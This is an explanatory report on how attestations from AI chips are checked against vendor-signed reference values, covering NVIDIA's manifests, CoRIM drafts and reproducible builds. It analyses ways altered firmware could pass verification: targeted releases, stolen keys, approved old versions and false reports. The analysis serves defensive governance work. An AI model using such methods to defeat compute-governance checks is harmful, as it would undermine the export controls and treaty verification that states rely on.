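# Reference values, reproducible firmware and transparency logs for checking attestations from AI chips

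## What an attestation is checked against, and how altered firmware could be approved

Remote attestation lets a computer chip give a distant party evidence of what software it is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of code it starts, signs the list of fingerprints with a key held in its hardware, and sends out the signed list. The other party compares this with a list of fingerprints of acceptable code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, notes that NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have all built or announced security features of this kind for AI chips. Customers mainly use them to run private workloads on machines that somebody else owns. Researchers and legislators have since proposed higher-stakes uses in export control and AI treaties.

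The result of the check depends on that second list. Its entries are called reference values, and for AI chips they usually come from the company that designed the chip. If that company, or someone acting through it, adds the fingerprint of altered firmware to the list, the altered firmware passes even if the chip reports accurately and the check runs correctly.

### Firmware, hashes and signatures

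Firmware is the code that runs on a chip's controllers and starts and manages the chip. It runs beneath the operating system and can constrain what the chip does for as long as it runs. The vendor (the company that designs the chip and signs its firmware) can replace most of it with an update, but a small part is fixed in read-only memory when the chip is made.

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length string, called a hash, from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. For hash functions still considered secure, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file. Two parties can therefore check whether their copies of a file of many megabytes are identical by comparing a few dozen characters.

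A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps one secret and uses it to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced that signature on exactly that message. This check does not establish who had the secret key at the time or why they signed.

Attestation of an AI chip usually involves at least three kinds of signature. The vendor signs each firmware file, and under secure boot the chip will not run a file without a valid signature. The chip signs its attestation report with a key that should never leave the hardware. The vendor also signs the reference integrity manifest (RIM), the file in which it publishes reference values, as NVIDIA does for its data-centre chips. A thief who obtains one of the signing keys does not automatically have the others.

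### The check, step by step

When the chip powers on, it first runs the code in read-only memory. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes an arrangement called layered attestation, in which this code hashes the next piece of firmware before starting it, that piece hashes the one after it, and so on. Each layer must protect the hashes it takes so that later code cannot rewrite them. These hashes are called measurements. Nothing runs before the first code to measure it, so somebody outside the chip has to vouch for it.

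The verifier, the party or service that checks reports, sends the chip an unpredictable number called a nonce. The chip puts the nonce and its measurements into an attestation report, signs the report and returns it. The verifier then checks the signature, using a certificate in which the vendor vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the request, which rules out an old report being replayed, but it doesn't show when the measurements were taken. Birkholz and colleagues point out that they may date from start-up, long before the request. Start-up measurements will not reveal whether an attacker has since changed the code in memory.

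The verifier turns to the reference values only after that. It checks each measurement in the report against the list. A measurement may have to equal one value, belong to a set of values or, for something like a version number, fall within a range. If every measurement passes, the verifier issues a positive result, and somebody acts on it.

The names for the parties to this exchange come from *RFC 9334*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023. It is an informational document, not a binding standard, but later work on attestation has largely adopted its vocabulary.

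| Role | What it does | Who fills it for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the attestation report, or "evidence" | The chip |
| Verifier | Checks the report and issues a result | A service run by the vendor, a cloud company or the customer |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A customer deciding whether to send data; potentially a regulator |
| Endorser | Vouches that the chip and its key are genuine | Usually the vendor |
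| Reference value provider | Tells the verifier which measurements to accept | Usually the vendor |

One organisation may hold several roles. A vendor that runs its own verification service acts as endorser, reference value provider and verifier for a chip it designed, so the relying party has to trust that one company at every step.

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft format for exchanging reference values, lists manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible providers. Under the draft, each supplier would ideally provide the values for the component it knows best. For a treaty between states that distrust the chip's designer, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create the values jointly by emulating a compliant boot on hardware that protects each side's secrets.

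### A hash is only an identifier

In 2004, when attestation was new to personal computers, Sadeghi and Stüble objected in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* that a report gives a machine's configuration, as a chain of hashes, while the party requesting it usually wants to know the machine's properties. Examples are whether the machine keeps programs apart from one another and whether it complies with privacy law. Working out these properties from the configuration requires analysing the code, which they thought "difficult, if not impossible" for the complex systems of the time.

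Their commercial worry was that a film distributor unable to analyse every operating system and patch would approve a few mainstream ones and shut out Linux. They proposed that a trusted third party evaluate each configuration and certify its properties, so that the machine could attest to those properties without revealing its configuration. The third party still has to do the analysis, and everyone else has to trust it.

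The same gap exists in AI chips. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) restates the point by calling a digest "just an identifier, not a semantic guarantee". How much this matters depends on what else the verifier can get. If the vendor publishes the compiled file, the verifier can hash it and disassemble it. If the vendor publishes source code that anyone can rebuild bit for bit, the verifier can compute the reference value without the vendor's help. If the code is secret, as it is for much AI-chip firmware, the verifier receives only the reference value. It can then establish that something with that hash is running, but it has to trust the reference value provider for everything else.

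Comparing an attestation with reference values catches people who alter firmware without the provider's approval, such as a cloud technician or a black-market buyer who wants to remove a restriction. It does not protect against the provider itself. In a 2024 FOSDEM talk, *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, Malte Poll and Paul Meyer concluded that any software vendor the verifier relies on can mount an attack by supplying the reference value of a malicious binary. Birkholz and colleagues also acknowledge in their security analysis that an attacker who can change the reference values compromises the whole process. The talk's subtitle calls remote attestation "worthless" without reproducible builds, which goes too far because the comparison still catches unapproved changes.

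### Why a regulator or treaty partner would want the reports

Large-scale smuggling undermines US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one response, in which trusted servers at known locations send the chip a signal and time its reply. The time taken sets a maximum distance between the chip and each server. Chip makers could add this feature through a firmware update. But firmware that let a second device answer with the chip's key would defeat the method, so a regulator using it has reason to check which firmware the chip is running.

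The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text, which allows a mechanism based on software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one such as inspections. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. The Act is not yet law. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom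 America, 2026).

Treaty proposals require more of the firmware. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given AI model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers firmware that permits only approved functions, for example by blocking training runs spread over more than 16 chips. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic and power, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists these as adaptable for such purposes. The same survey cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms are at low technological readiness, without working prototypes. In each scheme, one state would rely on reports from another state's chips, and altered firmware on the approved list would make those reports falsely reassuring.

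### Who might want altered firmware approved

The vendor controls the usual route to approval and has commercial reasons to please customers and governments. It might hide a defect or quietly relax a restriction for an important buyer. A disloyal employee with access to the release process could do the same without the company's knowledge.

The vendor's home state can use that route by legally compelling the vendor or by pressuring it. It might want firmware that copies secrets out of a foreign data centre, or that disables chips in a crisis. Vendors' software already openly serves their governments' policies. Faisal reports that at the end of November 2026, NVIDIA announced that certain foreign cloud companies will have to install Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring program that can keep track of chips for audits by American officials. Nothing suggests that this involves altered firmware, but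 a foreign government could reasonably ask what an unannounced product might do.

The state that hosts the chips has the opposite interest. Under a treaty, it might want its chips to report compliance while they train a forbidden model. The data centre's operator might want the same for profit, with or without its government's knowledge. Neither normally controls the signing key, so they would need the vendor's help, a flaw in the firmware or a stolen key. But if the vendor is based in the host state, as Huawei is in China, the state being inspected can pressure the company that supplies the reference values.

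Last, a thief of the signing key could be any of these parties, another state's intelligence service or a criminal group.

Commercial security designs usually assume that at least one of the companies involved is honest. For treaties, Baker and colleagues instead assume that the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user may all collude under government direction. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this differed from the threats they normally plan for.

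### Five cases

In a *general release*, the vendor signs altered firmware, ships it to every chip of a given model and publishes its hash as the new reference value. All customers see the same value, so they can't detect the alteration by comparing values with each other. The scheme's weakness is that thousands of organisations hold a copy of the file, and any of them might find the alteration if the code is in a form they can read.

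In a *targeted release*, the vendor ships the altered firmware only to chosen machines, perhaps those in one data centre, and the ordinary firmware to everyone else. The altered build needs its own reference value, which the vendor can add to its general list or give only to the verifier that checks those machines. Few people receive the altered firmware, and those who do may have no reason to examine it.

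A *stolen or seized key* lets somebody outside the vendor's release process approve firmware. With the firmware key alone, they can make a chip start altered code, but a strict comparison fails because the code's hash is not on the verifier's list. If they can also sign manifests, they can supply the missing hash. Vendors can prevent permanent damage by revoking a stolen key, but only after they notice the theft. If a state has seized the key by legal order, the vendor may know but be unable to disclose it.

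With an *old flawed version still approved*, an operator doesn't need to alter any file. The vendor fixed a security hole in a later version but left the old version's hash on the list, perhaps because many customers had yet to update. The operator installs the old version, lets the chip measure it, and then uses the hole to take control. The measurement is genuine and the signature is valid. Rollback protection, which makes a chip refuse versions older than the newest it has run, prevents this attack where it works, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* pairs its firmware restrictions with it. A verifier can also prevent the attack by deleting the old hash from the list.

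A *false report* bypasses the list because the chip reports approved measurements while running something else. One way to do this is to copy the chip's attestation key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that some manufacturers generate these keys outside the chip and then load them, so a copy exists in the factory, at least for a time. An endorser could also certify a key that never belonged to a genuine chip. The altered firmware could also be in the layer that takes the measurements. Baker and colleagues observe that firmware attests to itself, so malicious firmware may hide its own presence, and that inspectors may have to strip sample chips layer by layer and scan the memory that holds the earliest code. Better reference values don't help against false reports, because the measurement is already wrong when it reaches the verifier.

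### A worked example of a targeted release

Suppose a vendor's current firmware has the hash 7c41 (real hashes are far longer). The vendor prepares a second build, with the hash e90b, that is identical except that it copies encryption keys to a hidden area of memory. Machine A, in an ordinary data centre, runs the first build, and Machine B, in the data centre that the vendor's home state wants to watch, runs the second.

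| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware running | Ordinary | Altered |
| Measurement in the report | 7c41 | e90b |
| Chip's signature on the report | Valid | Valid |
| Result if the list holds only 7c41 | Pass | Fail |
| Result if the list holds 7c41 and e90b | Pass | Pass |

With only 7c41 on the list, the check works as intended. Machine B accurately reports e90b, the verifier finds no match, and the relying party withholds its data. The vendor then issues a signed manifest that adds e90b, with the description "maintenance release". Machine B's firmware and report haven't changed, but when the verifier repeats the same steps, it finds a match and passes the machine.

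A verifier might notice that very few machines report e90b, but that alone would prove little, because vendors have legitimate reasons to issue fixes for one board design or one large customer. Checking whether a value is on the list also does not involve counting how many other machines report it. If the vendor sends the new manifest only to the verifier responsible for Machine B, nobody else learns that e90b exists, and Machine A's owner could search every manifest it has received without finding anything wrong. Proposals for a public log of approved firmware aim to close this gap by requiring that a value be published where everyone can see it before any verifier accepts it.

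## The case for reference values signed by the chip vendor

A chip vendor that supplies the reference values can approve a second build in the way just described. There are still good reasons to have the vendor supply them, and any rival scheme has to match what the vendor can already do.

### Why the vendor is the usual provider

The vendor compiles every build, so it knows them all, including fixes for a single board design and releases that few customers installed. An outsider knows only the builds on machines it can examine. The CoRIM draft recommends that the best-informed supplier provide the reference values for each component. By that rule, the values for a chip's firmware should come from the chip's vendor.

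The vendor can also have the values ready when the firmware ships. NVIDIA generates its manifests in the builds that produce its drivers and firmware. Anyone else would have to obtain the release, install it on a machine they believed to be clean and record what the chip reported. Until then, every machine with the new version would fail attestation. If the release fixed a security hole, operators would have to choose between staying vulnerable and suspending the check.

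NVIDIA also argues that hosting the manifests itself saves each customer from maintaining a repository, and that keeping them outside the customer's infrastructure prevents an intruder who controls a data centre from adding values.

Signing also makes the vendor accountable. If a published value turns out to belong to malicious firmware, the signed manifest is evidence against the vendor, which could deny responsibility only by claiming that somebody stole its key. *Move fast, make shit*, a blog post by a confidential-computing developer, argues that signing software makes a one-off build containing malware stand out. The developer thinks that a provider has no business reason to attack its own customers, and wants attacks to be detectable if somebody compels the provider to carry one out.

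Finally, a customer who buys a chip already depends on its vendor for the circuits, the code in read-only memory and the certificate that identifies the chip as genuine. A separate reference value provider would be one more organisation that could make mistakes or take bribes, and the customer would still depend on the vendor for the rest.

### How NVIDIA's check works

NVIDIA has the most developed system of this kind for AI chips. It covers the company's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), starting with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the GPU side works. Much of the detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), for which Gu, Valdez and colleagues intercepted the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100.

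Part of the H100's firmware, the VBIOS, is stored in flash memory on the card. Other parts come with the driver, the software that the host computer uses to control the GPU. At start-up, the driver passes these firmware files to the GPU, which checks NVIDIA's signature on them before running them. NVIDIA therefore produces separate manifests for driver releases and VBIOS releases.

NVIDIA distributes both through its RIM Service, which can return a list of identifiers for all available manifests or the manifest for a given identifier. Contributors to an IETF wiki queried the list in April 2025 and found entries for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network cards and switches. For example, the identifier NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 is for driver release 535.104.05 for the GH100, the processor inside the H100.

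As Gu and colleagues reconstructed it, the check then runs as follows.

1. The verifier establishes that the GPU is genuine. It collects a chain of five certificates that leads from NVIDIA's root certificate to the key that signs the GPU's reports. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, so that a compromised driver can't substitute a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
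2. The GPU sends its signed report. This contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.
3. The verifier uses those versions to request the two matching manifests from the RIM Service.
4. The verifier checks the manifests. Each one has its own certificate chain, separate from the GPU's, and the verifier again supplies the root certificate from a local copy. It then checks the signature on the manifest.
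5. The verifier compiles a list of "golden" measurements from the two manifests and compares it with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

A customer can run these steps with NVIDIA's local verification software or send the report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which carries out the whole check.

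NVIDIA groups what it measures into six categories:

- static hardware configuration
- the firmware and VBIOS
- the state of the hardware as it initialises during start-up
- runtime states and configurations, which can change while the GPU operates
- microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU
- "signed opaque data", which NVIDIA describes only as proprietary structures used in attestation

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results the verifier reports, includes a check that the driver and VBIOS manifests don't both supply an active value for the same record. Because each manifest covers its own records, NVIDIA doesn't need a separate manifest for every pairing of driver and VBIOS. For ten releases of each, it needs 20 manifests, although customers could combine the releases in 100 ways.

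Another check confirms that the version in the manifest matches the one the GPU reported. Because the verifier looks up whichever version the GPU is running, an old, flawed release can pass for as long as its manifest remains available and valid. NVIDIA can revoke a certificate in the manifest's chain or put it on hold, which produces a warning. The results also include the driver and VBIOS versions, so a relying party can set its own minimum versions.

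### The modified driver that passed

In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer described compiling and loading a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the host's operating system. The developer had assumed the driver manifest contained hashes of the kernel modules and was surprised when the check still passed.

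The reply explained that the GPU measures its firmware, including the files that the driver loads onto it, the VBIOS, and the fuses (settings burned permanently into the chip). The kernel driver runs on the host's main processor, where the GPU doesn't measure it, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check it directly. The "driver" manifest therefore lists values for the firmware that ships with the driver.

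The gap matters because the kernel driver could expose a customer's data while the GPU passed every check. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GPU negotiate a shared secret and derive from it all the keys that protect data passing between them, so a driver that leaked the secret could expose that data. The developer concluded that the attestation of the main processor would have to cover the driver. The reference values for that check normally have to come from whoever assembled the virtual machine's software, so a customer who accepts all of NVIDIA's values still needs a second provider.

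The developer also asked whether anyone could reproduce the GPU's measurements without querying a GPU. The reply did not answer that question.

### The manifest formats

NVIDIA's GPU manifests follow a model from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body that also created the standard for the security chips in ordinary computers. The *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model* (2024) defines what a manifest should contain and leaves the file format to other specifications. A *base RIM* identifies its creator and carries a signature. It may also contain hashes of *support RIMs*, which are files that hold more measurements. The model allows not only manufacturers but also system integrators, resellers, IT support organisations and the owners of the machines to create manifests.

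For GPUs, NVIDIA writes the manifest in XML, using an existing standard for software identification tags. The sample in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* is for the GB100, a Blackwell-generation processor. It names the product and driver version and lists a 48-byte hash for each numbered measurement. Each measurement also has an "alternatives" field, set to 1 in the sample, which appears to give the number of hashes the manifest accepts for that measurement. If so, NVIDIA could approve a second build without giving it a new version number.

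CoRIM is a more compact binary format that the IETF is developing for use across the industry. Birkholz and colleagues, who include employees of NVIDIA, Arm and Huawei, published draft 12 on November 1, 2026. The draft is in working group last call, the group's final round of comments, and is meant to become a Proposed Standard.

A CoRIM file contains one or more smaller documents, which can each link a component to its expected measurements. Contributors to the IETF wiki decoded a CoRIM file for the ConnectX-7, an NVIDIA network card used to connect servers. The table shows the file's main contents, with the hashes shortened. The meanings of the five measurements come from NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

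| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | NVIDIA | The company that vouches for the values |
| Manifest identifier | ConnectX-7_28.39.4082 | Product and firmware version |
| Component identifier | 15b3102115b3003300-28.39.4082 | Hardware identifier and firmware version |
| Measurement 1 | 00000001 | Version 1.0.0 of the measurement layout |
| Measurement 2 | f8f6ea6f… | Hash of the first-stage boot firmware |
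| Measurement 3 | 0598af8e… | Hash of the second-stage boot firmware |
| Measurement 4 | 52cf172e… | Hash of the third-stage boot firmware |
| Measurement 5 | 6ac2edc7… | Hash of the fourth-stage boot firmware |
| Link | A web address and a hash | Where to find the signer's certificate, and how to recognise it |

The file doesn't describe what the four stages of firmware do. It also has no expiry date, although the format has an optional field for one. The signer's certificate is valid from 2025 to the end of 2039, so the four hashes could remain acceptable for 15 years unless NVIDIA revokes the certificate or verifiers apply a stricter rule.

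The contributors also found that the entry holding the measurements names the vendor but not the product, so software that collects entries from many manifests can't sort them by product. They had to remove two outer labels before their tools could read the file, because a later draft of the format had dropped those labels.

CoRIM allows parties other than the vendor to issue reference values. When a reference value matches a measurement, a verifier that follows the draft records who issued the value, and the verifier's own policy determines whose confirmation is enough. Draft 12 also covers manifests with multiple signatures. A treaty body could therefore require one signature from the vendor and another from an independent laboratory without inventing a new format.

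### What other suppliers publish

| Product | What is public |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | Signed manifests for driver and VBIOS releases |
| NVIDIA network devices | Signed CoRIM manifests |
| Google Cloud's virtual machine firmware | Signed measurements and the firmware binary |
| Intel and Arm confidential-computing processors | Draft CoRIM profiles and the source code of some components |
| AMD Instinct accelerators | Firmware version numbers, but apparently no reference values |
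| Google TPUs | Apparently no reference values |
| Chinese AI accelerators | Apparently no reference values |

In April 2025, the ConnectX-7 was the only product on NVIDIA's service with a CoRIM manifest. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* now lists the ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 as well. The company also publishes the ConnectX manifests alongside its official firmware releases. These manifests follow draft 06 of the CoRIM format, and NVIDIA may change them once the standard is final.

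Google publishes more than NVIDIA does for its GPUs, but for a different kind of firmware. Google's cloud customers can rent confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains how to retrieve a signed "launch endorsement" for the firmware that starts such a machine. The endorsement lists the measurements to expect in different configurations, such as different numbers of virtual processors, and identifies the source revision the firmware was built from. It also contains a hash of the firmware file, which customers can use to download and check the file.

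A match gives the customer a copy of the firmware to disassemble, but it does not show that the firmware is harmless, because Google supplies both the hash and the file. Amazon Web Services goes further by offering firmware that customers can rebuild from source.

Google's documentation also shows how a supplier's wish to avoid disruption can make a measurement less informative. These machines have a virtual security chip, whose first register normally identifies the firmware. Google upgrades the firmware when a machine resets but keeps that register's value the same. It presents the constant value as a benefit, because updates then don't cause attestation to fail and block customers' workloads. A verifier that checks only this register can't tell the old firmware from the new, so it also has to check the processor's own measurement against the endorsement.

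Intel and Arm have each worked on a profile that adapts CoRIM to their processors. *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2026) adds measurement types unique to Intel. *Arm CCA Endorsements* (IETF, 2026) defines formats for firmware measurements and for the keys needed to check reports from Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Both are drafts, and a common format does not oblige anyone to publish values in it. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024), Intel's TDX modules, Arm's Trusted Firmware and AMD's SEV firmware are open source. All three support confidential computing on general-purpose processors, not AI accelerators.

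AMD advertises attestation for its accelerators, but no equivalent of the RIM Service. In its brochure for the Instinct MI355X, AMD promises secure boot and attestation of the GPU's identity. The May 2026 firmware release notes for the MI300X list the version of each component (AMD, 2026). An operator can use a version number to choose which release to install, but a verifier can't compare it with a hash. AMD also runs a public key distribution service, but it appears to serve AMD's processors rather than its accelerators.

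Google follows a different model with its TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own data centres. In Private AI Compute, its cloud service for processing personal data, Google supplies the chip, the software and the checks between machines. The service uses a hardened TPU platform. Only attested workloads run on the trusted machines, which attest to each other before exchanging data. Outsiders have some assurance from a review by the security company NCC Group, whose ten consultants spent 100 person-days examining the service, including the TPU platform (NCC Group, 2025). But the review covers the system at only one point in time, and it doesn't give an outside verifier hashes to compare with a report from a TPU.

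Chinese companies help write the standards. A Huawei employee co-wrote CoRIM, and an Alibaba Cloud employee co-wrote *Concise Selector for Endorsements and Reference Values* (Howard, Fossati and colleagues, 2026). However, no Chinese maker of AI accelerators, including Huawei, appears to publish a list of reference values. A foreign inspector would have to ask the manufacturer for them or get them through an agreement between governments.

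Even where values are public, a verifier has to write separate software for each vendor. The slides for the IETF's *CoSERV* (2025) describe existing services as having proprietary interfaces and incompatible data formats. CoSERV, proposed by Howard and colleagues, would give these services a common query language. At an IETF hackathon, developers used it to query both NVIDIA's RIM Service and AMD's key distribution service. Vendors would still decide what to publish and sign, but a common interface would make it easier for independent organisations to collect and compare manifests.

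### Why ordinary servers have no public list

Reference values can go uncollected when no single company is responsible for them, as has happened with servers. Nearly every business server contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what the machine runs as it starts. TPMs have been standard for twenty years, yet no public database lists the measurements to expect from them. In *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* (2026), Ryan Hurst, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, attributes this to the way TPMs combine measurements and to the number of suppliers involved.

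A TPM has a small set of registers. It doesn't store each measurement separately but mixes it into a register with a hash function *H*:

new value = *H*(old value, new measurement)

The final value depends on every measurement that went into the register and on their order, so changing one component or starting two drivers in the opposite order changes the result. Some machines don't start everything in the same order each time, so identical software on identical hardware can produce different values.

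Hurst gives the example of an organisation with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four operating-system kernels and three initial disks (the temporary file systems used during start-up). That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations of register values for one hardware model, and 360 for five models. Adding start-up options makes the number effectively unlimited. The components come from different companies, and none of them knows which versions a customer will combine.

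Organisations avoid this problem by using the event log, a list of the individual measurements that went into the registers. The verifier recalculates the register values from the log. If they match the values the TPM signed, the measurements in the log are authentic, and the verifier can assess each one separately. In Hurst's example, it then needs only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 component hashes per model. NVIDIA's 64 separate records offer the same advantage without a log.

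The verifier still needs to know what each measurement refers to. According to Hurst, Intel requires a confidentiality agreement before it discloses how it takes some firmware measurements, and Dell adds configuration data in undocumented formats. The hashes also don't cover the descriptions in the log, so an attacker can change them without affecting the signed result.

Most organisations end up recording measurements from machines they believe are clean and using those as reference values. Each organisation has to repeat this work after every update. If a machine it measured already contained altered firmware, the hash of that firmware becomes an accepted value.

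*RFC 9683*, *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, requires the authorised software supplier to make signed reference values available, but the document is informational, so a manufacturer that ignores it isn't breaching a standard. Hurst cites the requirement and reports that manufacturers are under no obligation to follow it and that most don't. The document covers only network equipment such as routers and firewalls. It gives the requirement as one of several assumptions that simplify the design, and a few paragraphs later it states only that the supplier "should" provide the values.

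Hurst wants vendors to publish signed values for every release, as part of a wider set of shared infrastructure. NVIDIA already does this for its GPUs and for complete systems. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* covers each system software and firmware release, but only for register values that stay the same across machines and configurations. This supports the practical case for vendor signing, because NVIDIA controls enough of these products to know what their measurements should be. The owner of an ordinary server has to gather this information from several companies.

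### One company approves the firmware and the list

NVIDIA's separate certificate chains for firmware and manifests protect against some key thefts. Somebody who steals only a firmware signing key can load altered code onto a GPU, but no manifest will contain that code's hash unless the thief can also sign one. The separation doesn't protect against NVIDIA itself, which controls both chains.

NVIDIA could release altered firmware to specific targets through its normal procedure by giving that firmware its own version number and signed manifest. The verifier would request the manifest automatically, and NVIDIA's procedure never requires a person to decide whether to accept the new build.

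The public list of identifiers offers some protection, since anyone who checked it regularly might notice an unexplained version. But NVIDIA operates the list and could leave an entry out, or show different manifests to different customers. The request in NVIDIA's guide includes a key linked to the customer's developer account, although the IETF contributors did not need one in 2025. For its attestation service, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the unique identities of GPUs, which it says it uses to provide the service and for security and troubleshooting. There is no sign that NVIDIA has used this information to single out a customer. A customer who was given a different manifest would have trouble detecting it, because nothing in the procedure makes verifiers compare manifests.

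This also weakens the accountability argument. A signature is useful as evidence against the vendor only if somebody keeps the manifest, obtains the firmware and works out what the code does. In a targeted release, the victim may be the only outsider with a copy.

A customer might reasonably trust the chip it bought in 2024 without trusting every firmware update that the vendor's government could demand in 2027. A chip's circuits are fixed once it leaves the factory, but its firmware can be changed throughout its life. The argument that customers already trust the vendor doesn't account for this difference.

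The vendor knows more about its chips than outsiders do partly because it keeps details secret. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which of two processors inside the H100 produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk pointed to one and the company's patents to the other. They noted that this doesn't affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the GPU. But if outsiders can't find out which processor writes the report, they can't calculate what it should contain.

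The problem extends beyond NVIDIA. *On Attestation Dilution* (Castes, 2026) proposes counting the hashes in an attestation that the person checking it can't recompute from source code. An attestation under Arm's CCA contains nine software hashes, and a typical cloud customer knows the software behind only one of them. The software behind the other eight includes the code that produces the attestation and firmware with full access to the customer's memory. Castes considered a looser measure, under which it would be enough to identify and trust each program's author, but rejected it because people then tend to rely on the party they are trying to guard against.

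Hurst ranks four ways of using TPM measurements by the assurance they give. Accepting any value signed by a trusted key comes third, behind comparing measurements with a fixed list and assessing each event in the log, and ahead of merely confirming the machine's identity. NVIDIA's verifier compares exact hashes, but it takes them from whatever manifest NVIDIA has signed for that version, so the result is only as reliable as NVIDIA's control of its keys and its willingness to refuse improper requests. That may be enough for a bank worried about its cloud provider's staff, but not for a government worried about NVIDIA or the US government, because NVIDIA both signs the firmware and supplies the list of acceptable firmware.

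## The case for rebuilding firmware from public source

A verifier can stop relying on the vendor's list of expected hashes if it can compute them itself. The vendor must publish the firmware's source code, and the build must be reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. The verifier compiles the firmware, hashes the result and compares that hash with the one in the chip's report. A vendor that wanted altered firmware to pass would have to publish the alteration as source code.

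Poll and Meyer reduced the idea to one line in their FOSDEM talk:

reference values = *f*(source code)

Without such a function, they argued, a verifier can check who supplied a binary but not what it does, so they called attestation "worthless" without reproducible builds. They added that a service provider can't solve the problem by compiling everything itself, because its customers then have to trust the provider as the last remaining software vendor. They want end users to check attestations against values that outsiders have reproduced.

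Reproducible builds began as a defence against attacks on build servers. An intruder on such a server can add a backdoor to the binary without changing the source, so reviewing the source won't reveal it. Rebuilding the source on another machine and comparing the two binaries exposes the change. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) names Bitcoin and the Tor Browser among the projects that have adopted reproducible builds for this reason.

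### Why two builds of the same source differ

Two people who compile the same program usually get different binaries, because details of their machines end up in the output. *Variations in the build environment*, a guide from Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes builds with identical output, lists 16 kinds of variation. The table gives the main ones and the usual fixes.

| What varies | How it gets into the binary | Usual fix |
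|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Tools record when they ran | Set a standard variable to the date of the last source change |
| File order | Different disks list the same files in a different order | Sort the files first |
| Folder names | Compilers record where each source file was | Replace the start of the path with a fixed string, or always build in the same folder |
| User and machine names | Build scripts record who compiled the program and where | Set fixed names |
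| Language settings | They change text encoding and default values | Use the same settings everywhere |
| Compiler and library versions | Different versions generate different machine code | Specify the exact version of every tool |
| Random values | Some tools use random numbers or leave old data in unused memory | Fix the starting number and clear the memory |

Some older tools ignore the standard date variable. For these, Reproducible Builds suggests removing the timestamps afterwards or running the tool with a fake clock.

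A single large program can have most of these problems at once. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds*, the kernel can record timestamps in three places, as well as the names of the user and the machine that built it. Identical code can produce different binaries if it is built from different commits. The kernel also has an option that shuffles the layout of its internal data to hinder attackers, and builders who use it must all use the same random seed to get the same binary. Publishing the seed makes the build reproducible, but it also lets attackers work out the layout.

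Signatures need different treatment, because a rebuilder doesn't have the vendor's secret key and can't generate the same signature. Reproducible Builds' *Embedded signatures* describes three solutions. The developer can publish the signature as a separate file, which rebuilders copy into their own build. F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, does this. A comparison tool can also skip the signature, or another tool can remove it from the official release. Somebody has to check either tool carefully, because the bytes it skips or removes might change how the program behaves. For an AI chip that refuses unsigned firmware, the first method would let an outsider reproduce the complete file without gaining the ability to sign other firmware.

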